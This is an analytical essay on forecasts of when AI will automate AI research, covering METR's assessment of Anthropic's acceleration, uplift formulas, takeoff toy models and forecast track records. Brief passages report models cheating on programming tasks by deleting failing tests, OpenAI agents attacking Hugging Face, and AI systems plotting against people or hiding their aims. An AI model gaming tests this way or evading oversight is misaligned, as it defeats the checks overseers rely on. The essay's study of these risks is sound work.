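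The doubling time comes partly from the same surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those figures imply that the uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about three and a half months because the newest model was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to researchers who thought progress was slower. He points out that the growth rate is still right if employees exaggerate by the same proportion every time.

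Estimates based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than if three separate teams had reached the same answer, because the same few people chose the assumptions for all three methods. Revenue depends on prices and competition as well as on what the AI can do.

### How the dates have moved

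In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released the new model and moved its dates later. It has since moved them earlier three times.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
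| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the change. METR had revised its tasks, and the trend on the new set was faster. New models had also kept up the fast pace that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he cut the 80% horizon he thought the Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one.

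One forecast moved by more than a year, partly because of a change in measurement rather than in AI. When METR (2026) introduced revised tasks in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. The difference was small for a typical model.

The November change was much bigger than it looks in the table, because the Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main cause of the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues worked out from it that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup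 by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations. A straight-line extension of AI's recent improvement in research taste put the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated pointed to late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that employees reported gave mid-2028.

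They also kept only the AI Futures Model's simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. Half of these reached the Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. The dates became later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because AI's contribution then grew more slowly than in most of the simulations they had first kept.

The February date deserves the least trust. It comes from the few simulations that happened to match a surprising result, and the group had not worked out why the rest were wrong. In the median of those simulations, AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's staff finding none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although Anthropic's internal models may be better than the public ones METR tested, and designing evaluations is only one part of research. The simpler extrapolations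 don't depend on the filtered simulations, but they still rely heavily on data from one company.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, it implies superintelligence within a year. She calls the calculation naive, and it does not make a year the best estimate. It does show how short a forecast can become when the forecaster assumes that faster progress keeps producing still faster progress.

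### Asking experts and crowds

Forecasters can also ask people for a date and leave them to weigh the evidence. These people can consider things that no curve includes, such as a shortage of power stations. Averaging many answers cancels some individual mistakes, but not a mistake that everyone makes.

Large surveys have a more basic problem with their questions. In the 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for when AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for when it could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart. Respondents clearly had no settled forecast behind both answers. The survey also predates useful AI agents, so it is weak evidence of what researchers would answer now.

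People known for forecasting well don't necessarily forecast AI well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. A crowd's predicted date may therefore be too late, though one period of fast progress doesn't prove that the same bias will continue.

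Individual experts have changed their estimates sharply since METR's assessment of Anthropic, and Mowshowitz collected many of their reactions in November. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people are overreacting.

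These opinions should not count as many separate pieces of evidence, because most of these people read the same report about the same company in the same fortnight. Mowshowitz makes the related complaint that much of the shift was people catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been telling them for months.

### Forecasts from inside the companies

Researchers at AI companies can see unreleased models and unpublished experimental results. They also have reason to sound optimistic, because a company that seems close to automating research will find it easier to attract investors and staff.

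OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported "strong progress" towards that goal. It also stated that the company had met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 date is a target, and companies choose targets partly to motivate people. The automated researcher would also work under human supervision, so it would be less capable than AI that could replace every human researcher at the company.

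Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its share offering, without giving a date, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, so this statement is probably more careful than a remark in an interview. But a prospectus also has to warn of possible risks, and "may" commits the company to very little. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

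Outsiders have trouble checking these claims. Anthropic let METR look inside the company but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It did so to avoid helping other developers, which is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment.

Even so, insiders' predictions deserve some weight, despite their interest in promoting AI. Todd found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Reading "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have worked fairly well. Kokotajlo and colleagues give insiders' predictions modest weight for a different reason. They argue that if nobody at the AI companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so the fact that some do must be some evidence for it. Many other researchers at the companies expect it to take longer.

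### The case for a much longer runway

The sceptics' best argument is that AI could keep improving at full speed on tasks a computer can check without gaining the judgment that a Superhuman AI Researcher needs. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. This works well when a computer can check an answer in seconds, but much less well for choosing a research direction, where the result may take a year to arrive and experts may still disagree about it.

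If AI did 80% of research work instantly and people still had to do the other 20% at their usual speed, research would go five times faster. It would not get any faster than that until AI could do some of the remaining work.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI that is superhuman at AI research may still not beat top experts at almost everything, because other fields need data that AI companies don't have and can't generate on their own computers. Even a superhuman programmer that can run a million programs overnight can't complete a ten-year medical trial in that time. METR's assessment of Anthropic concerned only AI research, so someone who already expected progress to stall after AI became superhuman at that research has learned nothing from it.

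Tadepalli also doubts the reported speed-ups from AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's researchers put theirs as high as 12 times, and his own earlier analysis used a figure of seven. He calculates that if AI really made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of them than give up its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

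The comparison is a little unfair, since GPT-5.2 was already useful and OpenAI's researchers were not choosing between AI and no AI. Starting Kokotajlo's formula from an uplift of 1.3 instead of 2 also delays the Automated Coder by only about nine months, to early 2029. Tadepalli's other explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is more damaging to the forecast. The company may have given its researchers many more chips for experiments. If so, part of the speed-up came from spending that can't keep growing so fast, and the feedback loop is weaker than it looks.

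In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. They also found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

For the time left to be decades, though, progress on judgment has to be much slower than on other skills, or stop, or depend on something that more chips and more AI labour can't supply. A skill that starts far behind but improves at the same exponential rate as the others adds a year or two to the time left. Any of the three conditions is possible, and Opus 5.5's improvement at designing evaluations is weak evidence against them. But the sceptics also have little data. Naam's comparison of growth rates covers only June to October, and Tadepalli argues against 2027 but offers no date of his own.

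### How far apart the estimates are

| Source | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated researcher under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
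| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| AI academics, 2023 | AI better at every task | Median of 2047 |
| AI academics, 2023 | AI better at every occupation | Median of 2116 |

This spread comes partly from the different milestones and partly from the age of the survey. The forecasts also make different assumptions about policy. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which is the right assumption for judging a pause. A forecast that already allowed for regulation would include some of the delay that a pause is supposed to add, so adding the pause on top would count that delay twice.

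Recent forecasts cluster in the next few years, but the individual probability distributions behind them can extend decades later. In August, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030. His colleague Brendan Halstead had the same 10% date, but his 90% date was January 2050. Lifland's dates were June 2027 for 10%, January 2030 for 50% and October 2070 for 90%. The three used the same model and much of the same data, but their 90% dates spanned forty years. The November evidence brought their central dates much closer together.

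## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Forecasts of the time left moved so much in November 2026 because of evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. The mechanism is a feedback loop. A model that writes the code for an experiment in minutes lets researchers test more ideas each week. Some of those ideas go into the next model, which writes better code and may also help choose the experiments. If each generation of models shortens the time needed to build the next, progress accelerates even without more researchers or chips.

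Suppose dangerous AI is 24 months of work away at the old pace. If companies now work 1.7 times as fast, they will get there in about 14 months, even if the pace rises no further. If the pace also doubles every year from then on, they will get there in a little over ten months.

An estimate of the runway that assumes the present pace will continue can therefore shrink by more than a month each month. Suppose the remaining work would take 24 months at the present pace. A month later, 23 months of that work remain, but if the pace has risen by 10%, it will take just under 21 months, so the estimate has dropped by about three months. Someone who had foreseen the rise would have estimated 22 months at the start, and that estimate would have dropped by only one.

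A forecast that extends a trend that has already steepened, such as METR's 3.6-month doubling time, includes at least part of the acceleration. Dividing that forecast by 1.7 would count that part twice.

### Why faster researchers don't make progress equally fast

AI that makes a company's staff 1.7 times as productive does not make its models improve 1.7 times as fast. Cotra explains that researchers raise effective compute only by making training methods more efficient, not by adding computing power. If half of all progress comes from better methods and half from more computing power, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

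Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research labour and chips for experiments matter about equally, and uses a standard formula from economics (Cobb-Douglas) in which the speed of research then rises with the square root of the labour. Let *u* be the uplift, here for all research staff and not only engineers, and *a* the share of progress that comes from better methods. If the supply of chips grows as before, then

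overall pace = (1 − *a*) + *a* × √*u*

With *a* at one half, the formula gives these results:

| Staff uplift | Speed of improving methods | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

An uplift of 1.7 speeds up progress by only about 15%, and a company would need an uplift of almost six to progress 1.7 times as fast.

Even that may not be enough for long, because a company that makes discoveries twice as fast also uses up the easy ones twice as fast. It then has to keep raising the uplift to hold its new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that a company that has been progressing at double speed for several months needs an uplift of around ten, though she considers much higher and much lower figures plausible.

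An uplift of ten means that each researcher thinks, reads, talks and types ten times faster. That is a very strong claim, stronger than saying each has gained nine assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* turns this definition into a test. A company has an uplift of four if it would be equally happy keeping its AI or losing all of it and having every technical employee work four hours for each hour on the clock, without tiring. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level.

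It has been hard to measure how much AI speeds up the work. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower. It began a larger trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judged the results unreliable. METR had lost keen users of AI, and it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who applied. It also could not accurately time people who ran several AI agents at once.

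Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly exaggerates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. That spring, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of only about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. With a factor of 1.6, the formula gives an overall pace of about 1.13.

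### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR tried to measure the overall pace directly from Anthropic's internal records, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment for the work, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work in detail.

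METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 times or three times the old one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's team did not all agree.

Applied to the invented case of 24 months of work at the old pace, METR's figures make a large difference:

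| Pace | Basis | Time the work takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 18 months |
| 1.4 times | Benchmark trend for all developers together | 17 months |
| 2 times | METR's central estimate for Anthropic | 12 months |
| 3 times | High figure that would not surprise METR | 8 months |

The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

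That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Anthropic's models are also getting close to the top scores on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

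Comparing Anthropic with its own past can also mislead, because the company improved rather slowly for a while before late 2025 and a return to normal could look like an acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. One possible explanation METR gave is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would mean that part of the company's speed-up isn't real. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

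Anthropic's unreleased models, however, make it less plausible that progress jumped only once. METR placed each of them on the timeline at the date when most of Anthropic's staff got access to it, and the scores kept rising at the faster rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic built its Mythos model, with the same rate of progress before and after. The distinction matters because a single jump would shorten the time left to make AI safe by a fixed number of months, while a lasting increase in pace would keep shortening it.

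#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

The 80% applies only to the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress. If the pace has doubled, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. The same calculation with the benchmark figure of 1.9 gives 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast.

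The interviews show how AI might have this effect. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause. In informal emoji polls, staff reported an average speed-up of about 12 times, but METR gave these polls very little weight. An uplift of 12 in Cotra's formula produces a pace close to METR's, but the match could easily be luck, because the formula's values are guesses and people are poor judges of their own speed.

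Any speedup comes mostly from people using AI in their research, rather than from AI doing research alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

#### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can still check the benchmark trend, but they cannot check the measurements inside the training process, the estimates of progress in methods, or most of the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

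Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders trying to predict what comes next can't tell whether METR closely examined the supply of chips, for example, or how close it came to the opposite conclusion.

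Anthropic also planned to check how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion about it. The result would have helped to show whether AI was speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research. If it isn't, the time left to make AI safe is shrinking faster than the time needed.

There are still good reasons to take the central estimate seriously. METR is funded by donations, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and it alone decided on its methods and conclusions. Its staff had not expected much acceleration. Outside METR, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Evidence deserves more trust when it persuades people against their own predictions than when it confirms them. However, METR depends on companies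 for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions might reduce that access in future. One member of the team had also received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work.

Anthropic's own figures are fairly close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in a private version of the same report was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning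 threshold.

The evidence strongly suggests that Anthropic has sped up, and that AI is a large part of the reason. The size of the speedup is much less certain. A reader who trusts only the public data might estimate a factor of about 1.4, while one who trusts METR's judgment of the non-public evidence would estimate closer to two. These estimates apply only to tasks with clear instructions and answers, so the pace of progress on research judgment could be quite different.

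### Other companies and other measures

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

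Late the next month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps improve its successors, a significant factor in the company's better standing among frontier developers. He had an obvious interest in saying so while rivals were making similar claims.

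Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate. AI could then be doing a lot of the work while the index rises in a straight line. Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking about the most recent models, which the October figures would barely have captured. But to demonstrate acceleration, DeepMind would have to show that its pace has changed, not just that AI plays an important role.

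Human review may also be slowing AI development. Ars Technica reported in October 2026 on a study in which human review offset the gains from AI coding. Suppose a programmer used to spend six hours writing a change and a colleague spent two hours checking it. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, but the colleague now needs seven hours to check unfamiliar code, the change still takes eight hours. A company could avoid this by checking less or by having AI do the checking. Both would speed up development but remove some of the human oversight that might catch a misaligned system.

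Faster growth in AI companies' revenue is weaker evidence of acceleration than it first appears. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies he tracks, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year throughout, and Anthropic's about ten times. The total accelerated largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it, which could happen without either company speeding up.

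A similar effect makes averages across companies a poor guide to the time left. That time runs out when the first company builds a dangerous system, so a steady pace at DeepMind is little reassurance if Anthropic's pace has doubled and Anthropic is at or near the front. DeepMind's report is more useful as evidence about causes, because it shows that a leading company can have AI write most of its code without visibly speeding up. Heavy use of AI coding therefore can't by itself explain what happened at Anthropic.

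### How long takeoff could last

The same feedback loop determines how long takeoff lasts. The AI Futures Project uses 1.5 years as an example. Davidson estimated a median of about three years in his 2023 report, but he started counting from an earlier point.

A toy model similar to ones that Davidson has used shows why the estimates vary so much. Suppose AI has taken over the research, and a company has a fixed number of chips. Each time the methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. How much this speeds up the research depends on the importance of labour compared with chips for experiments. Call the share that labour contributes α, so that doubling the labour multiplies the speed of research by 2^α. Meanwhile, ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much research as the one before. Then

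time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(β − α)

If α is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If α is smaller, progress slows down. With β set at one half and a first doubling that takes four months (both invented), ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, take this long:

| Role of chips in research | α | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings |
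|---|---|---|---|
| Chips never hold it up | 1 | 29% quicker | 13 months |
| Labour and chips matter equally | ½ | The same | 40 months |
| Chips matter three times as much as labour | ¼ | 19% slower | 8 years |

Changing only one number, which nobody has measured well, moves the estimate from about one year to eight. The middle row matches Cotra's assumption that labour and chips matter equally at Anthropic. Companies are also buying more chips, which would shorten the times in every row.

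Davidson's worry that researchers would end up waiting for chips applies even more to AI researchers, who could produce ideas far faster than a company could test them. Some questions about large models may also be impossible to test at small scale. The model above probably overstates the benefit of extra labour, because it assumes that extra labour always helps at least a little. If a company already has far more good ideas than chips to test them, adding researchers may do almost nothing.

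On the other hand, researchers can use extra labour to make do with fewer chips. They can check code for mistakes before a run, stop failing experiments early, and design smaller tests that answer the same question. AI researchers that work cheaply and never get bored could do this much more thoroughly than people. A researcher who picks the right experiment first also needs to run fewer. Anthropic's pace rose without faster growth in training compute, which suggests that these savings help. But this was at an early stage, when human labour was still scarce, so it is weaker evidence about a company with a million AI researchers and the same number of chips.

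### Months or years with human-level AI

A slower takeoff would give people more time with AI roughly as capable as they are, which might be the most useful period for safety work. In its essay *The Problem*, MIRI expects AI to move quickly from human ability to far beyond it. It argues that once AI can do a task at all, it usually becomes far better than people soon afterward.

Critics in the comments disputed the pattern, pointing out that AI could play chess and Go, write code and do mathematics long before it surpassed the best people. One defender of the essay accepted that the passage was exaggerated but kept a weaker claim, that the best humans are nowhere near the limit of what is possible. That claim is more convincing, but it doesn't establish how long AI would take to get from human level to that limit.

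The critics think a gap of several years would make the danger much more obvious to governments and to the companies' own staff. It would also give researchers time to study human-level systems for signs of misalignment, test ways of removing it, and use the systems to guard against more capable ones or to help with alignment research. One critic guessed that a three-year gap would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

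Yudkowsky did not think gradual progress would remove the central difficulty. He compared it to raising a dragon in a city. No matter how many years people spend with the dragon while it is small, they will eventually have to apply what they learned to one big enough to burn the city down, and they cannot practise on a dragon that size and survive a mistake. Slower growth gives them more time to learn, but the conditions still change when failure becomes fatal.

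A critic replied that some risk always remains when conditions change, but that this alone does not make failure likely. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The bad case is that AI systems begin to plot against people at about the same time as they become able to win. If they begin much earlier, people can catch them and try out remedies while the systems are still weak. If they begin much later, people will first have very capable AIs that are not plotting and can help.

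The time between an AI's first plotting and its ability to win depends partly on takeoff. Suppose, in the toy model, that two doublings of efficiency separate them. If these are the last two of the ten doublings, they take less than two weeks in the top row of the table, eight months in the middle row and almost three years in the bottom row. If they are the first two, they take almost seven months in the top row and longer in the others. So even a fast takeoff might leave some useful time, but only if the dangerous changes happen early.

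Current systems give the critics some support. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were misaligned enough to cause trouble but too weak to cause a catastrophe, which is the kind of early failure that researchers can study. Other important failures may not appear so early, and a system that hides its aims would be harder to catch. Yudkowsky had another objection, which applies however long the gap is. He pointed out that models were already cheating on programming tasks by deleting the tests they failed, and that no company had stopped developing stronger models while it fixed the problem.

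## Whether the end of the runway can be seen coming

Early failures buy time for safety work only if somebody notices them and can tell how close the serious danger is. The case for stopping now, instead of shortly before the danger arrives, also depends on how well people can predict its arrival. "Predictable" can mean four different things here:

1. Overall trends continue, such as the growth in the length of task that AI can complete.
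2. Forecasters can say when AI will gain a particular ability, such as breaking into a bank's computers without help.
3. Forecasters can say when AI will become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.
4. People would recognise such a system once they had built it.

Some of these can be true while others are false. Seismologists know roughly how many large earthquakes to expect in a decade but can't predict when the next one will come, though everyone recognises it when it does. A recession can take much longer to recognise. American economists announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

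AI has so far been more like the recession. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons grew through 2025 at a rate consistent with the earlier trend. But nobody could tell from the trend which tasks a new model would manage, as GPT-5's mixed results on two-hour tasks showed. To predict when AI will cross a dangerous threshold, a forecaster also has to know which horizon is dangerous, and the AI Futures Project could not say which one corresponds even to the Automated Coder. Anthropic and Cotra already disagree about whether the company has crossed a lesser threshold, the one it set for dramatically accelerated progress.

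### The dispute over sudden abilities

An older dispute was about whether abilities appear without warning. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, listed tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities "emergent". A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

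Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer, which is scored as correct only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it gives a correct answer about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% accuracy per digit, it gives a correct answer 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. The model's accuracy on each digit has improved steadily, but its score has gone from almost zero to well over half.

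*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, 2025) explains that multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because the forecaster has to predict the probability a model will give each wrong option as well as the right one. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% picks it if the three wrong options have 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if one of them has 40%.

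The reply made AI progress look less mysterious, but it is less reassuring about safety than it sounds. Many dangerous acts, like the ten-digit answer, succeed only if every part is right. The first successful ten-step break-in could therefore still surprise anyone who had not been measuring the individual steps.

### How the forecasts have done

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made many numerical predictions and has the best-documented forecasting record. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75%, but the figure depends somewhat on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories already gave 75% in February, but they considered that a worse indicator.

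The overall figure combines overestimates and underestimates. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, which was less than a fifth of the expected increase. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated progress on the software test, and they predicted only about half the revenue that the AI companies earned.

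An error in the estimated pace of AI progress matters more for forecasts of more distant events. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the same calculation gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028, so raising the estimated pace by ten percentage points brings superintelligence about half a year closer.

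In 2026, by contrast, AI mostly advanced faster than forecast. On January 14, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, so her 24-hour forecast allowed for only one more doubling in the remaining ten months. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

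That correction may have gone too far. In November, the best models had a horizon of about 40 hours, a working week, on METR's harder tasks. That is near the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. The comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks, and Cotra had warned that METR might not be able to measure the true figure by then.

The AI Futures Model made a larger error in a shorter time. In August, it gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that its authors inferred in November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a speed-up of that size put AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had overestimated that contribution in February.

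| Forecast | What happened | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: measurable progress in 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75% | Too fast |
| Survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 81% | Too fast |
| Survey: AI companies' combined revenue in 2025 | About twice the forecast | Too slow |
| Cotra, January 2026: a horizon of 24 hours by December | About 12 hours in February, and about 40 in November on harder tasks | Too slow |
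| AI Futures Model, August 2026: under 4% for a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | An inferred speed-up of 1.7 | Too slow |

Several forecasters expected too much progress in 2025 and too little in 2026, so someone who had learned from the first year to expect slower progress would have been more wrong in the second. For example, ryan_greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August, but progress fell well short of that. He then expected only a modest speed-up from AI in 2026 and was surprised by METR's findings.

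Even a good model will sometimes give a 4% chance to something that then happens, since a forecaster who makes 25 such forecasts should expect one to come true. The August miss is stronger evidence against the model than most such misses, because the whole forecast depends on the quantity it got wrong. But the inferred 1.7 could also be wrong, and if the true figure were 1.3, the model would look much better.

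### Why measurement gets worse as models improve

Forecasters also have trouble knowing how capable AI is today, because a test is a poor measure of a model that passes nearly all of it. A model with a 99% chance of passing each of the ten hardest tasks would usually pass them all, but one with a 75% chance on each would still do so about once in 18 attempts. Passing all ten therefore doesn't reliably distinguish the two models, and harder tasks would be needed to tell them apart.

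This happened with Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour estimate came with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Its failures gave some upper bound on its ability, but there were too few of them to make that bound precise.

Adding long tasks helps for a while. In January, METR raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and estimated how long the others would take. Changing the tasks also shortened the horizon's measured doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

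ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move a forecast by a little over four months at the current rate. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best programmers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, which could distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check for this bias.

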